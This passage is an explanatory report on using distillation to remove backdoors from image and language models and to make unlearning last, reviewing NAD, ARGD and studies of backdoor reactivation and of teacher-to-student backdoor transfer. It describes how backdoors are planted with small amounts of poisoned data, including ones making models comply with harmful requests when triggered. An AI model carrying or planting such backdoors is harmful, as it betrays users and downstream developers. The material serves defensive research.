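# Distillation as a way to remove backdoors and to make unlearning last

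## What distillation, backdoors and unlearning are

Distillation is a way of training one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get small, cheap models out of large, expensive ones. Since about 2020, researchers in security and AI safety have also asked what a student learns from its teacher besides the behaviour in its training examples. The evidence suggests that it learns what the teacher's outputs reveal on the training inputs, including probabilities too small to show in the teacher's text, but not abilities that sit in the teacher's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without affecting those outputs. The student may keep such abilities, though, if its own starting weights already hold them.

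The question matters because a model may contain a backdoor that an attacker planted, or a dangerous skill that later training has hidden but not erased. The owner could distil the model and discard the original if the student copied only the useful behaviour. But if the student also copies the backdoor or the dangerous skill, distillation spreads it to every downstream model.

### Distillation

The last layer of an image classifier or a language model assigns a score, or logit, to every possible answer, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a language model, the possible answers are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and the model repeats the calculation at each step of the text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named distillation and proposed training the student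 on the teacher's probabilities as well as on the correct answers. They argued that a good model's small probabilities are informative. For example, a teacher might give a picture of a BMW a slight chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and the ratio between those chances reflects how the teacher generalises.

Training on probabilities requires a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, it is

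KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring it down.

Suppose the teacher gives three candidate next words the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the student gives them 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The three terms are 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.106, 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.10) = −0.009, and 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) = −0.023. They add up to about 0.07. "Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities weight the terms. Swapping p and q gives about 0.15 for the same numbers.

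A student that sees only one word drawn from the teacher's distribution will see the first word nine times in ten. Training on that word pushes its probability up and pushes the other two down equally hard, since the student currently gives both of them 0.10. Training on the whole distribution instead pushes each word's logit in proportion to the gap between student and teacher. That gap is 0.01 for the second word and 0.09 for the third, so the third is pushed down nine times as hard. Single words would give the same correction if averaged over many draws from the same context, but the third word comes up only once in a hundred draws, and a training text may contain a given context just once. If a teacher's probability for some odd word rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, it will write almost exactly the same text as before, but its logits will differ measurably.

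Hinton and colleagues also amplify these faint signals by dividing the logits by a number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the least likely word counts for more in the student's training.

In one experiment, they distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every picture of a 3 from the student's training data. At first the student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because its bias towards answering "3" was too low. Once the researchers corrected that bias, it recognised 98.6% of them. The student's only information about what a 3 looks like came from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to pictures of other digits. So a student can still learn a subject left out of its training inputs, at least when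 the teacher has learned that subject and the teacher's full probabilities are available.

In this report, logit distillation means training the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each step. Sequence distillation trains the student only on text that the teacher has written. It comes from machine translation, where Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept the highest-scoring translation that a search procedure found for each, and trained the student on those translations. They acknowledged that a single translation captures little of the teacher's distribution. For German to English, the best candidate from their simplest search held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) lists "soft" as another name for logit distillation and "hard" for sequence distillation.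 In practice the two are also combined, as in *Inherited or Learned?*, a study of backdoored language models in which Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained some students on both the teacher's text and its probabilities, and others on the text alone for comparison. A student can also match the teacher's inner activations, the intermediate values between input and output, as in the backdoor defence that Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Neural Attention Distillation*.

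Distillation can also give a student properties of its teacher that the training wasn't meant to transfer. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) found that student image classifiers can inherit their teachers' way of locating objects, vulnerability to particular doctored images and insensitivity to certain changes in the input. But students don't copy everything. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites earlier work in which students scored well on a task but still gave different answers from their teachers on many individual inputs. A student's high score is therefore weak evidence of which other properties it inherited.

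### Backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. In the standard image example, from *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a detector of American street signs on data that included altered pictures of stop signs. The altered signs had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The network learned to recognise ordinary signs, but it also learned to classify stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

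In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to German when the trigger appears in its input. In a separate experiment, with a trigger that makes the model output gibberish, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable weights). For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A developer who distils a model trained on text from the open web can hardly be sure that nobody has planted a backdoor in it.

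A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. Its clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The detector that Gu and colleagues backdoored with a yellow-square trigger had an attack success rate of 90.3% and a clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Ordinary testing on clean inputs misses backdoors because the difference in clean accuracy is so small. A defence has to lower the attack success rate while preserving clean accuracy, because erasing everything the model learned would also remove the backdoor.

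Clean accuracy is harder to measure in language models because most prompts have no single right answer. Souly and colleagues therefore define it as the share of trigger-free outputs in which the model does not switch language. They also test strings that resemble the trigger, to see whether the model has learned the exact pattern or something looser. The planted behaviour can also be hard to identify. Several studies of distillation use a backdoor that makes the model refuse an ordinary request. Sumit and colleagues count only responses that open with the exact planted sentence, whereas Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, have a second language model judge whether a response amounts to a refusal in any wording. A student that refuses in its own words scores zero by the first method and may score high by the second, so rates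 from different studies should be compared with care.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability and keeps the rest. It requires a forget set, with examples of the capability to remove, and a retain set, with examples of what must stay. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a small model trained on English and Korean, with Korean text as the forget set and English text as the retain set. In another test, the model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Deleting personal data is a different task, which aims for a model equivalent to one that never trained on particular records. The forget sets described here only illustrate an ability and need not come from the training data.

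Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. One common method, Gradient Difference, adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set and limit its error on the retain set. After enough of this training, the model fails at Korean, but that alone doesn't show that the ability is gone from its weights.

Suppression hides a capability that the weights still support. After removal, the model would have to relearn the capability almost from scratch. The overview *SoK* (2025) describes methods that aim only for suppression. They leave the stored knowledge alone and change the prompt, the internal activations or the final scores so that the model does not give the unwanted answer. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) add a level between suppression and removal, where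 the internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but still present. They argue that suppression can be enough to prevent a leak of copyrighted text. Hazardous knowledge and backdoors need full removal, because an attacker who has the weights can work on them for as long as they like. None of the gradient-based methods in their survey achieved full removal.

The standard way to test whether unlearning has removed a capability or only suppressed it is a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set and measures how fast the capability returns. Lee and colleagues ran such attacks for 500 training steps at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment) and recorded, at every point, the attack that had recovered the most. Because any model can eventually learn Korean with enough training, they compared the unlearned model with one that was never trained on Korean,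 which they call the oracle. If the unlearned model relearns no faster than the oracle, the old weights gave the attacker no advantage.

Slow recovery under a relearning attack may only mean that the attacker chose poor data or settings. For image classifiers, *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) instead copies the original model's inner features for the forgotten class into the unlearned model and checks whether the model recognizes the class again. If it does, the later layers could still use those features, and the unlearning method had only suppressed them.

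The same doubt applies to backdoors, though people who work on them describe it in these terms less often. The attack success rate measures only the model's behaviour, so it can fall to near zero whether a defence removes the backdoor or just suppresses it. This rate alone is not enough to tell whether a little further training could bring the backdoor back.

### Where the student starts

The work on distillation as a filter covers quite different procedures, and the most important difference is what the student's weights contain before distillation begins. Inherited weights can carry a backdoor into a new network, as Gu and colleagues showed in an experiment without distillation. They took a backdoored detector of American signs, kept its early layers, and retrained the last ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right but only 61.6%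 of those with the trigger, although no Swedish training picture had contained the trigger.

A student can start from any of four places.

| Starting weights | What they hold before distillation | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|
| The tainted model itself | The full model, with its backdoor or unwanted capability | Li and colleagues, against backdoors; Lee and colleagues, as a comparison |
| A damaged copy of it | Remnants, fewer the heavier the damage | Lee and colleagues, in UNDO, a method that mixes noise into an unlearned model's weights |
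| Another trained model | Whatever that model learned in its own training | Mansurov and colleagues; Sumit and colleagues |
| Random weights | Nothing learned | Lee and colleagues, in their basic method |

Starting the student from another trained model works well for testing backdoors. A clean model wouldn't refuse a request because it contains a nonsense string, so if the student does so after distillation, the behavior must have come from the teacher or from poisoned prompts in the student's training data. Sumit and colleagues separate these two routes by also training students with no teacher. The same starting point is much less useful for a dangerous capability, because the other model may have learned the subject in pretraining, and distillation from a teacher that has unlearned it would then have to erase it again. How the starting model is related to the teacher can also matter.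 Some of the students of Mansurov and colleagues start from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) that the researchers used to make the teacher, while those of Sumit and colleagues are smaller models from the teacher's family.

A student that starts from random weights, called random initialisation, knows nothing at first. It has to learn everything, including grammar and arithmetic, from the teacher's outputs, which for a large language model means a training run on the scale of the original. Starting from a damaged copy of the model is an attempt to do only part of that training. Starting from the tainted model itself takes far less training, and a defender with little data may have no other option. Li and colleagues, for example, assume a defender who holds 5% of the original training set, all of it clean. But when the student starts from the tainted model, whatever distillation fails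 to overwrite stays in it.

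## Neural Attention Distillation and its tests, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Kota Yoshida and Takeshi Fujino proposed cleaning a backdoored image classifier by distilling it into a student model, using clean, unlabelled images that do not set off the backdoor. They then compared the two models' outputs on the suspect training data to identify the poisoned images, and fine-tuned the student on the rest.

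In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which Li and colleagues published the following year, the backdoored model is the student instead of the teacher. Its teacher is a partly cleaned copy of the same model. When clean data are scarce, starting from the backdoored weights preserves far more accuracy than training from scratch. A network of the same design that Li and colleagues trained from scratch on 5% of the usual data reached a clean accuracy of 61%, against 86% for the backdoored model.

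### How the method works

The defender first copies the backdoored model and fine-tunes the copy on the clean images, for ten passes through the data in the original experiments. The copy becomes the teacher, and its weights stay fixed. The defender then trains the original backdoored model on the same images, both to give the correct labels and to bring its inner activations closer to the teacher's.

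NAD compares activations by means of attention maps, which are unrelated to the attention layers of language models. A layer of an image classifier produces a stack of grids, called channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned feature responds at each position in the picture. An attention map combines all the channels at each position into one number. Li and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and got the best results by summing the squares:

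A = Σ |Fᵢ|²,

where Fᵢ is the i-th channel and the sum runs over all channels in the layer. The map shows where in the picture the layer responds, and squaring gives strong responses more weight. When Li and colleagues showed a backdoored network a picture with a trigger in the bottom right corner, the maps at all three depths they examined concentrated on that corner.

To compare two maps, NAD treats each as a list of numbers, divides it by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and takes the distance between the results:

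D = ‖ T/‖T‖ − S/‖S‖ ‖,

where T is the teacher's map, S is the student's, and ‖·‖ stands for length. Suppose the maps have only four positions, with T = (3, 4, 0, 0) and S = (3, 4, 0, 12). Their lengths are 5 and 13, so they become (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and roughly (0.23, 0.31, 0, 0.92). The distance between them is about 1.11, and the largest possible value for maps without negative entries is about 1.41. If the student's map were (6, 8, 0, 0), the distance would be zero, because the division removes differences in overall strength and leaves only the pattern.

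The student's training minimises the sum

loss = CE + β (D₁ + D₂ + D₃),

averaged over the clean images. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong labels. The three distances come from three depths in the network, and the weight β sets how much they count.

A distance as large as 1.11 would be typical of a picture that contains the trigger, but NAD never trains on such pictures. On a clean picture, the backdoor might add only a faint response at the fourth position, say 0.5 instead of 12, which would make the distance about 0.10. NAD has to remove the backdoor using such faint traces.

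### The original results

Li and colleagues tested NAD against six backdoor attacks on a small WideResNet, a standard type of image classifier. Five attacks used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and one used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images. Every defence used the same clean 5% of the training data. NAD cut the average attack success rate from 99.04% to 7.22%, while fine-tuning alone left it at 37.36%. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that contribute little on clean images and then fine-tunes, left it at 67.00%. Mode connectivity repair, which searches for a clean network along a path between two sets of trained weights, left it at 25.59%. NAD also reduced accuracy on clean images the least, by 2.66 points to 80.83%.

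NAD's advantage over fine-tuning was largest in a test designed to defeat NAD. Li and colleagues moved the trigger to the centre of the picture, where a network's attention normally falls, so that it would shift the attention map less. With the trigger at full strength, the attack still succeeded 90.77% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 5.83% after NAD.

NAD was less effective in some tests. Against the Trojan attack, whose trigger the attacker computes from the network itself, it left an attack success rate of 19.63%. With 1% of the training data instead of 5%, the average success rate across the six attacks was 35.93%. Li and colleagues also chose a different β for each attack, but a real defender doesn't know which attack was used, or whether there was one. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level, which requires no knowledge of the trigger.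 However, the headline figure comes from the tuned values, and a single setting might do worse.

Training for too long also hurts because the teacher is only partly clean, and the student began to overfit to it over 20 passes through the data. Li and colleagues recommend stopping after about five passes, when accuracy on held-out clean images levels off. Repeating the whole procedure five times did not help further, and in some cases the attack success rate rose by about two points.

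A teacher that never contained the backdoor is not necessarily better than a fine-tuned one. Li and colleagues also tried teachers trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data. Against BadNets, the patch-trigger attack of Gu and colleagues, these teachers lowered attack success to between 2.95% and 4.68%, about as low as the fine-tuned teacher did. But the teachers' own clean accuracy was only 61% to 65%, and their students reached 75% to 79%, compared with 81% under the fine-tuned teacher.

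### Why a half-clean teacher might be enough

With the standard teacher, the student ends up cleaner than the teacher. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because an attention map mixes the responses of backdoor neurons and ordinary ones, so matching the maps sends a training signal to the backdoor neurons even when clean images do not activate them.

The formula does not support the last part of that claim. The training signal that reaches a channel through the map is proportional to the derivative of its squared activation, which is twice the activation. If an ordinary channel has an activation of 2 at some position and a backdoor channel has 0.1, the backdoor channel gets a twentieth as much signal. A channel with zero activation gets no signal through the map, so the explanation can hold only for channels that clean images activate at least weakly. A silent channel might still change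 indirectly, because training also alters the earlier layers that feed it. These conclusions come from the formula, not from experiments.

The explanation is plausible for weakly active channels. When Li and colleagues matched channels one by one instead of combining them into an attention map, the BadNets attack success rate stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% for attention maps. When each channel is compared only with its counterpart, a backdoor channel that is weakly active in both networks shows almost no mismatch, so training barely changes it. In a combined map, the same channel receives a share of the correction for the whole position.

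### Successors and independent tests

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) objected in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD compares each layer only with the same layer of the teacher and ignores how the layers relate to one another. Their method, ARGD, treats the attention maps as the nodes of a graph and the distances between them as its edges. The student has to match both the teacher's nodes and its edges. A third loss term compares every student map with every teacher map and gives more weight to similar pairs.

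ARGD left an average attack success rate of 2.41% across six attacks. Xia and colleagues measured the effect of its three terms by adding them one at a time. Fine-tuning alone left a rate of 6.29%. Adding the node term, which amounts to NAD, lowered it to 5.70%, the edge term lowered it to 3.03%, and the third term to 2.41%. NAD therefore improved on fine-tuning by only 0.6 percentage points in this experiment, whereas Li and colleagues had found a gap of 30 points.

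The difference may come from the baseline. Xia and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model ten extra passes through the clean data, so it had about as much training as NAD's teacher and student together. Some of their backdoors were also weaker before any defence. One worked on 45.94% of triggered images, compared with 99.21% for Li and colleagues' version of the same attack.

Ying and Wu (2023), in *NBA*, argued that NAD and ARGD refine only the form in which the teacher's knowledge reaches the student, and that their success depends on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old behaviour while it trains on something else. Neither method activates the student's backdoor during training. Ying and Wu's method slightly alters the student's images so that some of them provoke responses like those to the real trigger, then trains the student to match the teacher's normal response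 to the unaltered versions. The altered images should also activate backdoor channels that stay inactive on clean images, which would provide the missing training signal.

The full method reduced the attack success rate to 1.52%, with a clean accuracy of 81.14%. Training on the altered images alone reduced the attack success rate further, to 0.53%, but clean accuracy fell to 77.24%. With only 1% of the training data, the full method did worse than ARGD.

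Xia and colleagues, like Ying and Wu, were promoting competitors to NAD. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) had no competing defence, although they were proposing an attack, in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They ran NAD with the code and settings of *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public toolkit that covers 20 attacks and 32 defences. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and 5% clean data, NAD left an average attack success rate of 29.04% across seven attacks.

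| Test | Attacks | Fine-tuning | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6 | 37.36% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Xia and colleagues | 6 | 6.29% | 5.70% | 2.41% |
| Ying and Wu | 6 | 7.45% | 4.68% | 2.77% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 | not tested | 29.04% | not tested |

*Average attack success rate left after each defence.*

NAD's results in Zhu and colleagues' test varied widely around the 29.04% average. Four attacks fell below 6%, including BadNets at 1.96%, but the other three stayed at 47.64%, 70.77% and 75.47%. Two of those three were not among the six attacks used in the first three tests in the table, which all used the same small network. The third, which blends a pattern into the whole picture, was among the six, and Li and colleagues had reduced it to 4.04%. Part of the gap must therefore come from the network, the strength of the attack or the choice of β. Zhu and colleagues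 also tested four newer defences, none of them based on distillation, which left averages between 2.09% and 6.80%.

### Whether the backdoor comes back

Even where NAD brings the attack success rate close to zero, it may have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested other cleaning methods for this problem by briefly retraining the cleaned models on data that included a few poisoned images. The test is the backdoor equivalent of a relearning attack, and the results are similar to those for unlearned language models, which often quickly relearn what was removed.

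In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, five cleaning methods each brought the attack success of four backdoors below 6%. After the retraining, attack success rose to between 55% and 100%. A model that had never contained a backdoor stayed at or below about 8% under the same treatment. This control rules out the retraining having planted a new backdoor, so the cleaned models must have kept something of the old one.

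Two methods did hold up. Exact purification fine-tunes the model on pictures that carry the real trigger and the correct labels. Its average rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%, but the defender must already know the trigger. Min and colleagues' own Path-Aware Minimization works with a reconstructed trigger. At each step it computes the correction at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, which drives the model further away from them. Its average rose from 2.24% to 4.55%.

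Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far cleaning moves the weights away from the backdoored model. They blended the weights of each cleaned model with those of the backdoored original in varying proportions and measured attack success at each. After exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until more than 80% of the blend came from the original. With the methods that failed, attack success passed 20% once the original's share was somewhat above half.

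They did not test NAD. But three of the five methods that failed also fine-tune the backdoored weights on a little clean data, as NAD does, so NAD would probably fail in the same way.

Researchers have tested NAD itself with altered triggers, which leave the cleaned model's weights unchanged. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that after NAD the original trigger worked on only 7% to 10% of images, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Other patterns, optimised to push the network's activations in the same direction as the original trigger, still worked on 63% to 85%. Without a baseline from clean models, these rates are weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because optimised patterns can fool clean networks too. When Zhu and colleagues searched for small changes to the trigger that would revive a backdoor, the same search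 succeeded 85% of the time on clean CIFAR-10 models and 94% of the time on defended ones. The retraining experiments provide stronger evidence because their clean models barely reacted.

A later reactivation test covered large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, retrained defended models on small amounts of poisoned data. Models cleaned by either of two pruning methods regained high attack success with as few as 50 poisoned samples. Only one of the methods, fine-pruning, had worked before the retraining, reducing attack success to 0.59% and 3.71% on the two attacks. After the other method, more than half of the triggered inputs still set off the backdoor, so the later rise in attack success is less informative.

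The backdoor returned much more slowly after Yang and colleagues' own method. This method compares the changes that fine-tuning made to the backdoored model's weights with those from a short clean fine-tuning run, then deletes the few directions of change that appear only in the backdoored model. The test did not include a model that had never been backdoored, so it does not show how close the method comes to removing the backdoor completely.

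Yang and colleagues did not test NAD, but their results cast doubt on its first step. They fine-tuned one of these models on 1,000 clean samples, and five of six attacks in an image-captioning task still succeeded more than 83% of the time. NAD makes its standard teacher by this kind of fine-tuning, so in a model of this size the student might have to learn from a teacher whose backdoor still usually works.

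## Whether backdoors pass from teacher to student, 2021 to 2026

In Neural Attention Distillation, the student starts from the backdoored weights. When the student is a separate, clean model, as in Yoshida and Fujino's 2020 proposal, it can acquire the backdoor only during distillation. Whether it does depends mainly on whether the distillation data cause the backdoor to affect the teacher's output, and also on how much of that output the student receives.

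### Image classifiers

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive distillation. Averaged over students of several designs, the attack succeeded 95.92% of the time on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on GTSRB. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues simulated the whole supply chain by uploading a backdoored classifier to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, downloading it from another account and distilling it by matching inner activations. The student still had the backdoor. Their own distillation method, which penalises the unusually high variance they had found in backdoored models' activations, lowered attack success by 85% on average.

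A high attack success rate on the student does not prove that it inherited a backdoor, because some triggers also fool clean models. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) rebuilt the attack of Ge and colleagues, whose code is not public, and tried the trigger on clean CIFAR-10 models. It worked on 94% of images for a clean teacher and on 95% to 96% for clean students. It worked on 92% to 96% for students of the backdoored teacher, so the backdoor added nothing measurable. On larger ImageNet images, the trigger hardly affected clean models but worked on 54% to 62% of images for students of the backdoored teacher. However, the backdoor had cut that teacher's clean accuracy from 74% to 27%, a drop any user would notice. These figures come from a reconstruction with its own settings, so they cast doubt on the 2021 results but do not refute them.

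Genuine backdoors can pass to image students too. Wang and Zhao also built backdoors whose triggers worked on fewer than 6% of images for clean models. After distillation on clean images, using the true labels and the teacher's outputs, these triggers worked on 93% to 99% of images for CIFAR-10 students and on 70% to 81% for ImageNet students. Even a plain white square worked on 75% of images for a CIFAR-10 student. Wang and Zhao suggest that such a backdoor slightly shifts the teacher's outputs on clean images, and that the student can copy this shift.

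A student can also acquire a backdoor when its teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) trained students from random weights with clean teachers and poisoned only the distillation images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary poisoning, which puts false labels on images containing a trigger, succeeded almost every time when the students learned from the labels alone. It almost never succeeded when they learned only from the teacher's outputs, because the trigger didn't affect those outputs, which in effect corrected the false labels. That protection failed when the attacker poisoned images that the clean teacher misclassified. The students copied the teacher's errors on those images, and attack success stayed above roughly 80% however much weight the teacher's outputs had in training.

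### Rare triggers in language models

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2 language model. Other researchers had trained these models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The student, a clean Llama 2 Chat model with 7 billion parameters, learned to match each teacher's logits on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with no planted examples.

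When given 300 harmful requests with the trigger, the teachers complied with 10.3% to 93.3%. No student complied with more than 5.7%, and three of the six students complied no more often with the trigger than without it.

Five of the teachers had attack success rates below 37%, so their students had little backdoor behavior to pick up. The strongest teacher provides a better test because it complied 93.3% of the time, and its student complied only 2.0% of the time. Both scored 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the clean Llama 2 model scored 46%, so distillation had evidently changed the student a good deal without giving it the backdoor.

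De Muri and colleagues attribute the result to the rarity of the triggers. Attackers choose odd strings so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and these strings appeared in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none. Logit distillation adds up the divergence between teacher and student over the contexts in the training text, so the teacher's response to a trigger has no effect if the trigger never appears there. On text without the trigger, a backdoored teacher and a clean one give nearly the same probabilities, so they should produce nearly the same student. Triggers made of common words did transfer, with attack success of up to about 60% on students. The transfer weakened when De Muri and colleagues removed the prompts that contained those words.

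### Text and logits compared

Mansurov and colleagues trained some students only on the teacher's text and others on its logits, limited to the 1,000 most likely tokens at each step. They did this with number sequences and with ordinary questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. Their teachers, a Qwen and a Gemma model, refused at least 98.5% of requests that contained the trigger. One trigger consisted of words common in the distillation data, and the other three, an invented word and two five-digit numbers, were rare.

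| Training of the students | Common-word trigger | Rare triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Text, number sequences | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Text, Dolly | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Logits, number sequences | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| Logits, Dolly | 57.5% | 22.2% |

*Share of triggered prompts refused, averaged over four students.*

After sequence distillation, the students responded to the triggers about as they had before. The teacher almost never refuses an ordinary question, so its text contains no trace of the backdoor. But its probability of refusing can still rise slightly when the question happens to contain one of the trigger words. After logit distillation on Dolly, the common-word trigger worked on 85.5% of prompts for the largest student.

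The students learned a less exact version of the teacher's behavior. None reproduced the planted sentence word for word, not even the student that refused 85.5% of the time.

The results for rare triggers are harder to reconcile with De Muri and colleagues' explanation. In the largest student, these triggers activated the backdoor on 41.5% to 46.0% of prompts after logit distillation on Dolly, although the students had seen no backdoor examples. De Muri and colleagues also matched logits, so the conflict remains even though Mansurov and colleagues describe the earlier negative result as one about sequence distillation.

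The teachers may explain some of the difference. Mansurov and colleagues' teachers reacted to the trigger nearly every time, but they also refused 2% to 5.5% of prompts without it, so their tendency to refuse may have shown slightly in ordinary data. Chat models also already refuse some prompts, whereas De Muri and colleagues' students had to overcome their safety training. Some students may also have learned to refuse prompts containing any odd string. Mansurov and colleagues did not test for this, since they compared triggered prompts only with unaltered ones.

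The results on number sequences support the idea that the distillation data must relate to the trigger for a backdoor to pass to the student. With logits, the rate for the common-word trigger fell from 57.5% on Dolly to 5.0% on numbers, while the two numeric triggers averaged 13.5%. Mansurov and colleagues had chosen numeric triggers because they expected this. But one result of 35.0% accounts for much of that average, and most of their runs used only one random seed.

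Knowledge of test questions passed through text as well as through logits. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes their test questions. The students' average score rose from 26.25% to 31.06% after sequence distillation on Dolly, and to 29.42% after training on the teachers' number sequences. A control on the smallest student weakens the result for numbers. Number sequences from a teacher that had not trained on GPQA raised that student's score by 2.02 points, compared with 3.54 points for the GPQA-trained teacher, a difference of three questions out of 198.

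ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, gives firmer evidence. The same student scored 56.31% after learning from number sequences produced by a teacher trained on ARC, and 47.44% when the teacher lacked that training. The Gemma students' scores barely changed in the same test, but training on ARC had not raised their teacher's score.

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how often each property affects the output. Training on a benchmark shifts a model's probabilities in many contexts, while an attacker designs a backdoor to change them as little as possible until the trigger appears.

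### Backdoors learned from the data

Distillation prompts may contain the trigger, for instance when a developer collects them from sources that an attacker can write to. Sumit and colleagues put a two-letter trigger into 150 of 3,000 prompts, or 5%, and let the backdoored teacher answer them all. The student could then see the planted refusal in the teacher's own responses. They asked whether it learned the same backdoor as the teacher or something broader, and measured this by selectivity:

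S = A − C,

where A is the rate of planted refusals on prompts with the exact trigger and C is the average rate on prompts with one of six other two-letter strings. A model that refuses at any odd string has a high attack success rate but a selectivity near zero.

In one experiment, the trigger appeared at a random position in the prompt. The Qwen teachers refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% of those with another string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03, so they did not distinguish the trigger from other strings. The students refused 12% of unaltered prompts, but the rise to 16% with the trigger is not evidence that a weak backdoor survived, because they refused slightly more often with other strings.

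A fall in selectivity can also mean that other strings now trigger the backdoor more often. In the same experiment, Gemma students still refused on 79% of triggered prompts, but their refusal rate on the other strings was 26%, compared with 14% for their teachers.

Sumit and colleagues trained some students without a teacher, using human-written answers to the same prompts. They used the planted refusal as the answer instead wherever the trigger appeared.

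| Model family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, end of prompt | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, end of prompt | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, end of prompt | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

*Selectivity, averaged over three training runs.*

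When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one, so they learned it mostly from 150 poisoned examples. The teacher mattered for Llama and Gemma when the trigger was placed randomly, and for Qwen when it was at the end. Those Qwen students were more selective than their teachers, which had refused when almost any two letters were added to the end of the prompt.

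Most of the Qwen teacher's contribution came through its text. Students trained on the text alone reached a selectivity of 0.40, closing about three quarters of the gap between students without a teacher and fully distilled ones. Sequence distillation therefore does not block the backdoor once the trigger is in the prompts. The text-only students scored higher than those without a teacher even though both groups were trained on identical refusals to the triggered prompts, and only the training answers to the other 2,850 prompts differed. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student fits a related model's prose more easily than human prose, which leaves it more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

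The data also determined where in the prompt the backdoor worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt still refused 44% to 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, but their students refused only 10% to 14%. An auditor who tested only the middle position would wrongly conclude that these students were nearly clean.

When the distillation prompts contained no triggers, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family and for both positions, even though these students also learned from the teacher's probabilities. This result agrees with De Muri and colleagues but doesn't settle the conflict with Mansurov and colleagues, whose students would also all have scored zero on an exact-match count like that of Sumit and colleagues.

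### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

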